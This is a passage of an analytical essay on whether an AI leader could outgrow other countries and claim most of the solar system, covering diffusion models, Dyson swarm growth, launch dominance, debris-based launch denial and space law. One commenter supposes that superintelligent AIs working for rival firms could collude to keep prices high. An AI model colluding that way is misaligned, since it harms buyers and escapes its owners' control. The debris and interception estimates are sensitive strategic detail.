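| 5% | 4.2 | 6 weeks |
| 0.25% (the company above) | 8.6 | 3 weeks |

Kokotajlo expects that a leader six months ahead would have more than half of the output that matters for further growth by the time the laggards had comparable AI, because he thinks the software and industrial explosions would overlap. The leader could then cut the others off. Davidson thinks this could happen, but is unsure whether capital would double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. He argues that a country such as Germany would have time to catch up if industrial growth still had many years to run.

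Binder's numbers support Davidson's view as long as factories use known methods. Even four-month doubling would be slightly too slow for a leader with a quarter of the world's industry, and the transition would be much slower. Kokotajlo's scenario requires new technology. He puts the probability that superintelligent AI could design and build nanoscale machines in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

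Even if all countries had equal software, a leader with ten times as many chips could stay ahead in AI by running ten times as many copies of the same system, and more factories would let it make more chips. Manufacturing technology might also keep improving long after AI software had levelled off. Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. If so, a country could gain a lead in industry after losing its lead in AI.

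That country need not be the one that led in AI. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. For example, if output doubled every year, a country with twice as much industry as the leader would still produce about 40 per cent more than the leader if it trailed by six months.

The leader's own companies might help build up industry abroad. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct workers in places such as Germany, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Most of the first robots that could copy themselves, and most of the robots they built, would then be abroad too.

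## Whether laggards reach the same technology

If companies from the leading country build advanced robots abroad, engineers there can study the machines and learn to make their own. How long the leader stays ahead depends on how fast other countries copy its technology and whether they ever catch up completely. Economists have modelled this process since the 1960s, and the history of poor countries gives some evidence of how well it works.

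### The Nelson–Phelps model

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) wanted to explain why well-educated farmers adopted new methods earlier than their neighbours. In their first model, the technology people use follows the best available technology after a fixed delay, which is shorter when people are more educated. The lag formula behind the case for a fading lead also assumes a fixed delay. Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this assumption, because people should adopt new techniques faster when those techniques are more profitable.

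In their second model, a laggard improves faster the more it has left to copy:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

T is the technology at the frontier, A is the laggard's technology, and φ is the fraction of the gap that the laggard closes each year. Sytsma's RAND model has a similar diffusion parameter, although it acts on the logarithm of the gap. If the frontier grows at a steady rate g, the laggard eventually grows just as fast, and its technology settles at a constant fraction of the frontier:

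A / T = φ / (φ + g)

The next table uses φ = 0.05, only as an illustration. The last column expresses the gap as a lag, ln(1 + g/φ) / g.

| Growth at the frontier | Laggard's level, relative to the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 71% | 17 years |
| 10% a year | 33% | 11 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.7% | 3.9 years |
| Doubling every 3 months | 1.8% | 1.5 years |
| None | 100% | None |

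As Latham-Proença expects, the lag in years shrinks as growth speeds up, but the laggard still falls further behind in productivity. A country that trails by 17 years today has 71 per cent of the frontier's productivity. If productivity doubled every three months, that country would trail by only a year and a half but have less than 2 per cent of the frontier's productivity.

Once the frontier stops advancing, the gap between laggard and leader approaches zero as long as the laggard has any education at all, as Nelson and Phelps point out. But it closes much more slowly than the fixed-lag formula implies. Suppose frontier productivity has been doubling every year when technology reaches its limits, and the leader has 30 per cent of the world's resources. The two models then start from the same gap but give very different results.

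| Years after the frontier stops | Leader's share of output, fixed lag of 3.9 years | Leader's share of output, φ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 61% | 73% |
| 4 | 30% | 64% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 20 | 30% | 39% |
| 50 | 30% | 32% |

With a fixed lag, the laggard repeats the leader's boom at the same speed and then stops growing. In the second model, the laggard initially grows at about 69 per cent a year but slows as it has less left to copy. The gap halves about every 14 years. The leader therefore keeps a majority of world output for ten years after growth ends, compared with less than three under a fixed lag, which gives it more time to claim new resources.

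A laggard with its own capable research sector is probably closer to the first model, since it can repeat the leader's discoveries without waiting for samples to copy. A country that depends on copying is closer to the second.

### Falling too far behind to copy

The Nelson–Phelps model is generous to countries that are very far behind. The further they fall, the faster they grow, with no upper limit. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare it with a version in which copying becomes harder with distance, perhaps because the most advanced technology does not suit a poor country's workers and equipment. The laggard's growth rate is then

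r + c(1 − A/T)

where r is the growth that comes from its own research and c is the most that copying can add. If the frontier grows faster than r + c, the laggard falls further behind every year. With c at 0.05 and no research of its own, a country would settle at 60 per cent of a frontier growing at 2 per cent a year. It would lose touch completely with one growing at 6 per cent.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and their results favoured the second. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because they estimated the threshold from the same data. In their main estimate, they could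 reject a formula without a threshold only at the 10 per cent significance level.

By 1995, schooling had spread so widely that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold. This is encouraging if the frontier grows at the American rate, but we can infer little from it about an AI boom, because the threshold rises with the leader's growth. If copying can add at most five percentage points a year to a country's growth, a leader growing at 30 per cent will leave behind many countries that have kept up comfortably until now.

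Even in this version, a laggard eventually catches up with a frontier that has stopped, as long as c is above zero. The time this takes depends on how far behind it is when growth ends. With c at 0.05, a country at 7 per cent of the frontier needs about 53 years to get halfway, and a country at a thousandth of the frontier needs about 138. In the Nelson–Phelps model with φ at 0.05, both would take 14 years or less. A leader that gets very far ahead might therefore have more than a century before the others get halfway, even if it does nothing further to hold them back.

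### What countries' experience shows

New technologies now reach poor countries fairly quickly. The economists Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries and found that the delay before a technology arrives has been shrinking. Poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries use the technologies they have has been widening. A country can have a few computers within years of their invention and still do most of its work without them decades later.

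This helps to explain how Mali could fall so far behind Britain even though it has phones and electricity. Britain's income is 25 times Mali's. If that gap reflects a fixed lag, then at 2 per cent growth Mali is about 160 years behind. In the Nelson–Phelps model, the same gap corresponds to a φ of less than 0.001, and Mali would need about 800 years to close half of it after the frontier stopped. Neither figure is a forecast, but they show how much depends on the mechanism.

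An International Monetary Fund working paper by Imam and Temple measures how long countries stay in the lowest of four productivity groups, with the quartiles of 1975 as boundaries. Its data cover 1,097 five-year periods. A country takes 44 years on average to leave the lowest group, which corresponds to a chance of about 11 per cent in any five-year period, and is still far from the frontier when it does. Countries leave the lowest group for capital in 16 years on average, and the lowest group for human capital in 32. They evidently find it easier to accumulate machines and schooling than to use them well.

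Countries with below-median human capital take 79 years on average to leave the lowest productivity group, and those above the median take 28. Imam and Temple treat schooling as a sign of wider capabilities, including management, infrastructure, finance and competent government. They do not claim that schooling itself causes the whole difference.

Poorer countries adopt some technologies much more readily than others. Tractors designed for other countries' wages and farms often stood idle in sub-Saharan Africa, where credit, fuel and repair shops were scarce. Mobile phones spread rapidly among fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala, who used them to compare markets before deciding where to land their catch. The phones solved a problem the fishermen already had and needed little else to be useful.

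If AI mainly makes skilled workers more productive, the countries that already have those workers gain most. If it makes foreign technology cheaper to understand, adapt and repair, it could help the countries furthest behind. In the Nelson–Phelps model, the first effect raises g and the second raises φ. Imam and Temple do not predict which will be larger.

### A moving frontier and a fixed one

All this evidence comes from a period when the frontier was moving. A country that grows as fast as the United States stays in the same productivity group, so it looks stuck in these statistics. If the United States stopped growing and that country continued, the same growth would count as catching up.

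Whether a lagging country could catch up fully after the frontier stopped growing depends on why it was behind. Take two countries that both have 36 per cent of the frontier's productivity while the frontier grows at 2 per cent a year. The first copies slowly, closing 1.1 per cent of the gap a year, but nothing prevents it from eventually catching up. Bad institutions prevent the second from ever using more than half of what the frontier offers, but it closes the gap to that limit faster, at 5 per cent a year (φ = 0.05). Their productivity would follow the same path for as long as the frontier grew at 2 per cent. After the frontier stopped growing, they would develop as follows.

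| Years after the frontier stops | Slow copier | Country with a permanent barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 14 | 45% | 43% |
| 50 | 63% | 49% |
| 200 | 93% | 50% |

We therefore cannot infer from past gaps how many laggards would eventually reach the ceiling. An AI boom would provide better evidence, because the slow copier and the country with the barrier respond differently to faster growth. If the frontier grew at 10 per cent a year for long enough, the slow copier would drop to 10 per cent of the frontier's level, while the country with the barrier would drop only to 17 per cent.

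A leader's share of world output depends mostly on whether its capable rivals catch up, and they are not the countries most likely to face a permanent barrier. The evidence for long stagnation comes mainly from very poor countries with little schooling, whereas China, Germany and Japan have already mastered difficult technology. Suppose a leader has 30 per cent of the world's resources, capable rivals with 50 per cent reach the same technology, and the remaining countries, with 20 per cent, stay at a tenth of its productivity forever. The leader would then produce 37 per cent of world output, which would not make it dominant, although the outcome would be a disaster for the countries left behind.

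### Why technology would be hard to keep at home

A leader that wanted to hold back capable rivals would have to stop them from copying its technology. In his Forethought essay, Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that it could. Even very little information can help a competitor. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, it published a graph of performance against the computation used, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also collect its outputs and train their own models on them. He considers it unrealistic to keep every copy of a phone, chip or robot out of a rival's hands.

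Davidson's other main argument is that American AI companies could earn far more by working with German manufacturers than by staying at home, because AI labour is worth most in combination with workers, factories and raw materials. If several AI companies competed for the business, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains. The American government could ban such deals, but its companies would lose a great deal of revenue, and Chinese AI companies might take their customers. Davidson also thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies, and themselves, for the sake of dominance.

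However, making products in Germany does not necessarily teach Germans the technology behind them, because an AI system could run a factory without explaining its designs to anyone. Davidson himself asks whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help foreigners copy the technology, or could gradually buy up the world's factories. In the comments, Kokotajlo compares the situation to the mines, railways and plantations that European colonisers built on other people's land. Davidson finds the comparison disturbing, but points out that Germany would still gain income, because the output would count towards German GDP and the German government could tax it.

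### Whether AI workforces would end leaks

Governments have often struggled to keep technology secret. In his 2019 post on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo notes that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. He argues, though, that a single AI project leaks far less than a whole economy. Even successful spying may not save much time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

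In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human needs to know the important secrets. Foreign spies would then have nobody to bribe or recruit, and they couldn't get jobs in a company staffed by AIs in a data centre. He also expects a leader with much better AI to be much harder to hack.

Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but suspects that they account for only a small part of diffusion and that selling and publishing matter more. An AI workforce also creates a new risk, because a thief who copied an AI model and had the chips to run it could take the whole workforce, while an employee who defects takes only what one person knows.

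Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how quickly laggards could copy the leader's technology. Kokotajlo argues that if AI makes the leader's progress 100 times as fast, people elsewhere will still take months to dissect a new product and work out how to make it, by which time it will be obsolete. He adds that some products might be too complicated for humans to understand. Davidson replies that copying is easier than inventing because imitators already have the product to study, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as it speeds up invention.

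In the Nelson–Phelps formula, the laggard's position does not change if φ and g rise by the same factor. Suppose φ is 0.05 and g is 0.02 today, and frontier progress becomes 100 times as fast.

| How much faster copying becomes | Laggard's level, relative to the frontier |
|---|---|
| No faster | 2.4% |
| 10 times | 20% |
| 100 times | 71% |

Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who has the AI. Kokotajlo had imagined superintelligent AI on one side and unaided humans on the other. He accepts that if Germany, France and Brazil had comparable AI, technology might spread almost 100 times as fast too. Davidson had imagined China six months behind the United States, with Europe using AI from both.

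Davidson estimates that in a very fast software intelligence explosion, even a six-month lead could give the leader the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He concedes that Germany, using Chinese AI, might then be unable to copy American technology quickly enough. But he expects the advantage to disappear when software progress levels off, which would leave laggards time to catch up if most industrial growth were still to come.

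### Whether the leader would sell its best AI

A laggard that can buy equally good AI does not need to develop it. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to keep its best systems for itself and sell the second-best, and he expects its rivals' own systems to be far worse than either. He thinks the leader would refuse to sell anything that might help a customer compete with it for space.

Davidson's answer depends on how many American AI projects there are and whether they also develop other technology. If two projects were about equally advanced, competition would probably push them to sell German companies AI for almost any purpose, including copying American technology. A single project that developed all the new American technology as well as the AI would have a strong incentive to forbid copying, because the designs would be its own. If a single project only sold AI and other American companies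 made the inventions, it would lose nothing by helping Germans copy them, so the American government would have to step in to prevent it.

A commenter doubts that competition would help the buyers, because superintelligent AIs working for different companies could coordinate to keep prices high. This is possible, but the companies' owners and the government might not want the AIs to collude.

Refusing to sell or share also has drawbacks for the leader. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) compares two projects to cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If a strong wind, representing public discoveries, provides most of the acceleration for both, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically, even though the distance between them grows slightly. A project that gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from outside therefore cannot preserve its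 lead, measured in time, just by hiding the other 10 per cent.

A commenter on the review suggests that secrecy could still become more effective. If a project can keep secrets for about as long as today but ideas arrive much faster, it can accumulate far more ideas before they leak. Kokotajlo agrees that this will be a factor but is unsure whether it would offset the shrinking lead.

### How much a leader would have to block

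A leader could gain a lot of time without completely stopping diffusion. The next table shows how much time a leader with 30 per cent of the world's resources would gain if productivity doubled every year until it reached the limits.

| φ | Time for the gap to halve | Leader's share of output when growth ends | How long it keeps a majority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 51% | 12 days |
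| 0.05 | 14 years | 86% | 10 years |
| 0.005 | 139 years | 98% | 110 years |

If other countries can copy half of the technology they lack each year, the leader barely has a majority of world output to begin with. If the leader can cut copying to a hundredth of that rate, it has more than a century to expand into space, but the gap still closes eventually. To stay ahead through secrecy alone, the leader would have to keep the copying rate φ at zero forever and prevent other countries from making the same discoveries independently.

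Kokotajlo agrees that other countries would catch up eventually "if left alone", but he expects the leader to interfere. A leader that foresaw a rival having similar AI in six months would look for ways to slow it down, and superintelligent AI would probably find some, whether through political manoeuvres or new weapons. He thinks an American company might do the same to its domestic rivals, for example by persuading the government to merge all AI projects under the company's leadership to beat China. Davidson considers sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If it kept everyone else from building superintelligent AI for years, companies such as ASML could no longer wait a few months and work with the second-placed developer instead.

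A leader that sabotages its rivals gives up the main attraction of outgrowing the world, which is that it requires no aggression. Rivals who noticed the attacks would have reason to retaliate while they still could. The leader would also have to keep attacking, because an operation that delays a rival by two years doesn't change the level of technology the rival eventually reaches.

A bloc of countries would also have to keep its own members loyal. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody outgrow anyone. He thinks this objection could fail in several ways, and a bloc might well bind its members with treaties or shared institutions. But a member that feared being shut out next would have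 a reason to keep trading with outsiders, and that trade would help the laggards catch up.

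## Whether a leader can claim more than its share of space

However long the laggards take to catch up, what the leader keeps afterwards depends mostly on what it claimed before they did. Davidson's bolder argument, that a leader might take more of the solar system than its share of world output, holds only if being early or being large brings an extra advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how fast industry in space could grow, who can get machines there, and what rivals would tolerate.

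### How a Dyson swarm could build itself

Most writers on this question start from a plan by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and they needed a large source of energy for the launches. They chose a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury, which is close to the Sun, rich in iron and small enough to have weak gravity. Their plan has four steps:

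1. Robots cover one square kilometre of Mercury with solar panels.
2. The panels power mines, and electromagnetic launchers that throw the mined material into space.
3. Factories turn the material into solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun.
4. The collectors beam their power back to Mercury, where it lifts more material.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task. They also assume that collectors deliver a third of the energy they intercept, that a tenth of this goes into launching, that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. On these assumptions, mining Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days.

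Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, and a square metre of collector weighs about four kilograms. On these figures, a collector can power the launch of enough rock to make another collector in less than three days. Processing the rock is the slow step. It takes five years, during which one collector can power the launch of material for almost 700 more.

To surround the Sun at Mercury's distance, a swarm that starts at one square kilometre has to double about 55 times. The whole project takes about 36 years, including processing, so the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. Most of the mining comes at the end because the last doubling needs as much material as all the earlier ones together. The six doublings in the last four years use more than 98 per cent of the total.

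Jordan Stone, whose post on contests for Earth, the solar system and the galaxy adapts this plan, treats the five-year processing time as the doubling time. The doubling time is in fact much shorter, but it does depend on processing. If each collector lifts material for r copies of itself a year and processing takes L years, the swarm's growth rate g settles where

g × e^(gL) = r

With the paper's assumptions, r is about 137.

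| Time to turn rock into collectors | Doubling time | Time to build the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 36 years |
| 1 year | about 2 months | about 10 years |
| 3 months | 3 to 4 weeks | about 4 years |

Stone expects a swarm to take 20 to 60 years. A commenter objects that this is too slow for a world with advanced AI, since a million-tonne space colony that doubled every month would match the mass of Mercury in four years. Stone agrees that five years of processing is extremely conservative and guesses that days or weeks might be enough, but he suspects that some scarce input would then limit the speed, such as materials for onboard computers or argon for the thrusters.

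A swarm would produce an enormous amount of energy long before it was finished. A thousandth of a full swarm would capture a thousandth of the Sun's output, which is about 20 billion times humanity's present energy use, or 7 billion times after conversion losses. Stone calculates that it would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth does, which is too low. At eight months per doubling, the builder would have a thousandth of the swarm less than seven years before completing it.

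### What a head start is worth

In Stone's version of the plan, a builder who starts slightly earlier has about five times as much energy as a rival when the swarm nears completion. With a doubling time of eight months, a fivefold gap corresponds to a head start of about 19 months. The next table shows how much of the Sun's output the earlier builder would get if both started with equipment of the same size, grew at the same rate and stopped when no sunlight was left.

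| Head start | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 98.5% |
| 1 year | 74% | 99.98% |
| 19 months | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 4 years | 98.5% | over 99.99% |

A country can therefore take far more than its share of space if its rivals start late. A late rival could compensate with a larger initial investment. Stone estimates that a first mover's collectors would cover 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival who started then would need to invest 80 times as much as the first mover did initially. In his example, the first mover spends $500 million and the rival would have to spend $40 billion.

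A cost of $40 billion is a lot for a company but not for the United States or China. It becomes prohibitive for them only if they keep waiting. If the swarm continued to grow 80-fold every four years, matching it would cost $3.2 trillion after eight years and $256 trillion after twelve, which is more than half the value of all the physical capital in the world. Stone doubts that anyone could build and launch $40 billion worth of collectors quickly, so money might not be enough even at the beginning.

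A rival could also overtake with better machines. Suppose it starts four years late with equipment of the same size. If its swarm doubles every seven months while the first mover's doubles every eight, it catches up 32 years after the first mover started, just before the Sun is fully enclosed. If its swarm doubles every six months, it catches up 16 years after the first mover started. But the first mover could copy the faster design, as laggards do on Earth.

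A commenter objects that rivals might not wait, since a country able to build self-copying machines in space could already be using them to expand on Earth. Stone answers that a weaker country might overtake a stronger one by putting its effort into space while the other concentrated on Earth. The weaker country might already have mines in space, spend a share of its income that others thought absurd, or work in secret. It could pass its project off as asteroid mining or hide it on the far side of the Sun, but he gives such concealment only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and not for long. Another commenter compares the gap between today's space technology and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. Closing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide.

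If neither surprise nor neglect is likely, the leader's head start is about as long as its lead in technology. A six-month lead would then give it 63 per cent of the Sun's output if the swarm doubled every eight months, and nearly all of it if the swarm doubled every month.

### Heat and materials

Waste heat might make taking Mercury apart much slower than Armstrong and Sandberg calculated. Near the end of their plan, a large part of the Sun's output goes to the planet. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a post on a personal blog, if all the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000.

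A builder who keeps Mercury's surface below a given temperature can use only as much power as the planet radiates at that temperature. The post assumes that every unit of energy spent on lifting produces another unit of heat. The resulting times are as follows.

| Surface temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years |
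| 4,000 K | 53 years |

The heat limit matters for the contest because a head start multiplies only while growth is exponential. A builder at the limit lifts the same amount of material every year, so a 19-month lead amounts to 19 months of mining, which is little in a project that takes centuries. Laggards would have time to reach the same technology while most of the material was still in the ground. But the leader could already be very strong by then, since Mercury at 2,000 kelvin would be radiating almost 400 times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun.

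Builders could avoid much of the heat by making lighter collectors. The plan allows for the equivalent of half a millimetre of iron, but Armstrong and Sandberg think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a rigid frame is more likely. A swarm that used only 1 per cent of Mercury would need less than 2 per cent of the energy, and lifting the material at 2,000 kelvin would take about 14 years.

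Stone prefers asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are small and scattered. He says they contain more than enough material, but this depends on how much the collectors weigh. The whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. If half of the belt were usable, collectors of the original weight would intercept about 0.7 per cent of the Sun's light. Collectors would have to be about 140 times lighter to intercept all of it. Even 0.7 per cent is about 15 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a leader could become dominant with asteroids alone.

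### Who can launch the first machines

Before machines in space can copy themselves, someone has to launch the first ones. The strongest claim about launch capacity is that SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's total once Starship, its largest rocket, is flying (Forethought 2026, notes to *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, the podcast episode with Davidson and Parrack).

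SpaceX launched more than 80 per cent of the mass that went into orbit in 2025, according to *SpaceX and the economics of space* (Pethokoukis, 2026). The 99 per cent share is still a projection, and one can test it with the payloads and flight rates in Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent*. The next table multiplies payload by flight rate for SpaceX's two rockets and for the largest Chinese and European ones.

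| Period | Starship and Falcon 9, tonnes a year | Long March 5 and Ariane 6, tonnes a year | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 (Falcon 9 only) | 3,200–3,800 | 210–330 | 91–95% |
| 2027–2028 | 7,300–17,700 | 450–640 | 92–98% |
| From 2029–2030 | 30,500–151,000 | 640–760 | 98–99.6% |

These shares are too high because the comparison leaves out China's other rockets. If SpaceX's competitors could launch ten times as much as the last row suggests, SpaceX's share would be about 80 per cent with 300 Starship flights a year and about 95 per cent with 1,000. The claim of 99 per cent therefore holds only if Starship flies about as often as SpaceX hopes and China fails to build anything similar.

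Recent events have made the American lead more plausible. Starship reached orbit and released satellites in September 2026. *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* (Dreier, 2026) reports that on 14 November the launch tower caught Starship's upper stage on its return from orbit, which no company had done before with a fully reusable second stage. But three other American rockets have had setbacks. Vulcan failed the day after the catch, New Glenn exploded on the pad, and Neutron has been delayed to 2027.

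The American government does not own this capacity. SpaceX has reportedly stopped taking new commercial bookings for Falcon rockets, and Dreier thinks it would rather launch its own AI data centres than other customers' payloads. Starship cannot yet release most military or NASA spacecraft. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, compares such companies to the East India companies, which gained market power on a distant frontier, exploited gaps in the law and blurred the line between business and state. If that comparison holds, a lead in launching might belong primarily to SpaceX and only secondarily to the United States.

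Launch capacity matters because exponential growth preserves the ratio between two starting sizes. If one side lands 99 times as much equipment as the other, and both double at the same rate, it ends up with 99 per cent of the swarm. The smaller side is 6.6 doublings behind, so to match the larger side it would have to start 4.4 years earlier if equipment doubles every eight months, or about seven months earlier if it doubles every month.

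The amounts are small compared with a national economy. At the weight given in the Mercury plan, one square kilometre of collectors would weigh about 3,900 tonnes. Starship could carry that to low Earth orbit in 26 to 39 flights, though taking it the rest of the way would require many more. Long March 5, at 20 flights a year, would need almost eight years. A country with modest industry and excellent rockets could therefore start well ahead of one with excellent industry and modest rockets. In the Forethought episode, Davidson and Parrack ask whether the United States could compensate in space if Chinese industry outgrew its own on Earth, and these figures suggest it could. But once factories in space can build everything they need, rockets from Earth add little, so the leader would have to exclude or outnumber a rival early.

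### Orbits, shade and blocked launches

The episode also covers other advantages of going first, including scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from failed designs. Slots are scarce around Earth, which has more than 16,000 active satellites, up from about 3,000 five years ago, and may have 100,000 by 2030, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK must prepare for orbital warfare think tank warns*. Satellites that need constant sunlight do best in a narrow band of orbits above the line between day and night. Good sites on the Moon are also scarce. Belfer Center's *New space race* describes the competition for the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice, and argues that whoever arrives first gains influence over later access.

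Orbits around the Sun offer far more room, but Stone points out that anyone, including a latecomer, can shade a rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun, which could start a race inwards. Building closer also saves material, because a sphere at a quarter of Mercury's distance has a sixteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance. But heat limits how close collectors can be. A sheet that absorbs all the light falling on it and radiates from both sides would reach about 260°C at Mercury's distance and about 790°C at a quarter of it, which is too hot for ordinary solar cells.

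Collectors at different distances circle the Sun at different speeds, so an inner swarm would not stay in front of one rival. If it blocked 10 per cent of the light, everyone further out would lose about 10 per cent on average, including the builder's own outer collectors. Shading therefore favours whoever has the best heat-resistant design, which could be a later arrival. This weakens the first mover's position unless it can keep others away by force.

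Blocking launches from Earth would be more decisive, and debris is one conceivable way. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note, estimates the danger to a rocket by multiplying the density of debris, the rocket's cross-section, the impact speed and the rocket's time in the crowded zone. A rocket crosses that zone in about eight minutes, so at today's density about one launch in two million would end in a fatal collision. After a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, debris might destroy about 22 per cent of the rockets launched. Launching would then cost around 28 per cent more, but rivals would still reach space.

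Deliberately blocking launches looks more feasible in theory. About 6,000 tonnes of one-millimetre grains in orbit would cause an average of one collision per launch. With 30,000 tonnes, the average would be five, and fewer than one in a hundred unprotected rockets would survive. Starship could carry the larger amount in 200 to 300 flights. But this estimate assumes that every grain that hits a rocket destroys it, and shielding would stop many of them. The grains would also destroy everyone's satellites, including the attacker's, and would need replacing as they fell back to Earth. An attacker could benefit only if it already had industry beyond Earth that no longer depended on launches.

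Weapons could be more selective. The United States plans to put interceptors in orbit for Golden Dome, its missile defence system, and an interceptor that can hit a rising missile can presumably hit a rising rocket. Davidson and Parrack discuss these interceptors and whether the United States could use its lead to "pull up the ladder" behind it. Parrack expects the country to build the ability to lock rivals out but not use it.

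Rivals are preparing countermeasures. Besides the jamming, lasers and attacks on launch sites mentioned earlier, Chinese scientists have simulated 99 satellites intercepting nearly 1,400 of SpaceX's Starlink satellites within 12 hours. A simulation is weak evidence of how such a battle would go, but a country that can destroy satellites need not match its opponent's launch capacity. A nuclear explosion in orbit would be a cruder option that damaged everyone's satellites. Such threats are strongest while the leader's industry is still near Earth and dependent on it, so rivals would have to act early, before they could be sure what the leader intended.

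### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds all the major space powers, leaves space open to every country. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". This also applies to private companies, since the treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Countries must also show due regard for others' interests and consult them before activities that might cause harmful interference, which would include deliberately shading others or creating clouds of debris.

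The treaty does not mention mining, so lawyers disagree about whether a company may own what it digs up. A 2015 American law entitles American citizens to possess, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, but says the United States is not claiming sovereignty over the bodies themselves. The Artemis Accords, which are non-binding, state that extraction does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation. The United States and seven other countries signed them in 2020, and dozens have joined since. The accords also let a country announce a safety zone around its operations. These zones are meant to be temporary, but one near a rare deposit of ice could keep others out much as ownership would.

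According to Brookings Register's 2025 opinion piece *Capitalism and the cosmos*, Russia and China defend space as common property, and no international body has clear authority over its resources. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and required an international system for sharing them, but none of the leading space powers joined. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan now license space mining.

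Recent changes have mostly affected procedure. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise space activities that no existing licence covers, probably including asteroid mining. A United Nations working group aims to finish drafting non-binding principles on space resources in 2027.

Current rules don't clearly forbid a company from mining asteroids, turning the material into solar collectors and putting them in orbit around the Sun. Stone notes that each step has a precedent. American and Japanese spacecraft have brought back asteroid samples that their governments treat as their own, and the Parker Solar Probe orbits the Sun and runs on sunlight. But the samples weighed a few ounces at most. Taking an entire planet apart would be hard to distinguish from appropriating it by use, and enclosing the Sun would leave others with nothing to use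 freely.

Existing law therefore favours a first mover while its operations are small. Nobody can own an asteroid, but in America's interpretation a company owns whatever it removes from one, so it can secure more by extracting faster. By the time its operations were large enough to make the legal case against it overwhelming, the first mover might be too strong for anyone to enforce the law. It could also leave the treaty lawfully, because any member can withdraw on one year's notice, and a swarm that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in that year.

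### When a later expedition arrives first

On trips beyond the solar system, leaving early can be a mistake, because a faster ship launched decades later may overtake one that leaves today. In 2006, Andrew Kennedy gave the name "wait calculation" to the reasoning about when to leave.

Suppose that the trip to a nearby star takes 100 years with today's engines and that attainable speed doubles every ten years.

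| Year of departure | Travel time | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 100 |
| 10 | 50 years | 60 |
| 20 | 25 years | 45 |
| 28 | 14 years | 42 |
| 40 | 6 years | 46 |

The ship that leaves in year 28 arrives first. In general, if attainable speed grows at a continuous rate g, waiting another year shortens the journey by more than a year while the journey would still take more than 1/g years. The best time to leave is when the travel time has fallen to 1/g, about 14 years in this example.

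Waiting no longer helps once engines stop improving. If progress in the example ended in year 20, the best choice would be to leave immediately, and nobody who left later would overtake. At technological maturity, ships arrive in the order they left, so a leader that reaches maturity six months early and launches at once reaches every star six months before its rivals. Ships it launches before maturity risk being overtaken by later, faster ones. This risk is smaller for factories in space, because their owners can send them better designs, whereas a ship in flight cannot easily change its engine.

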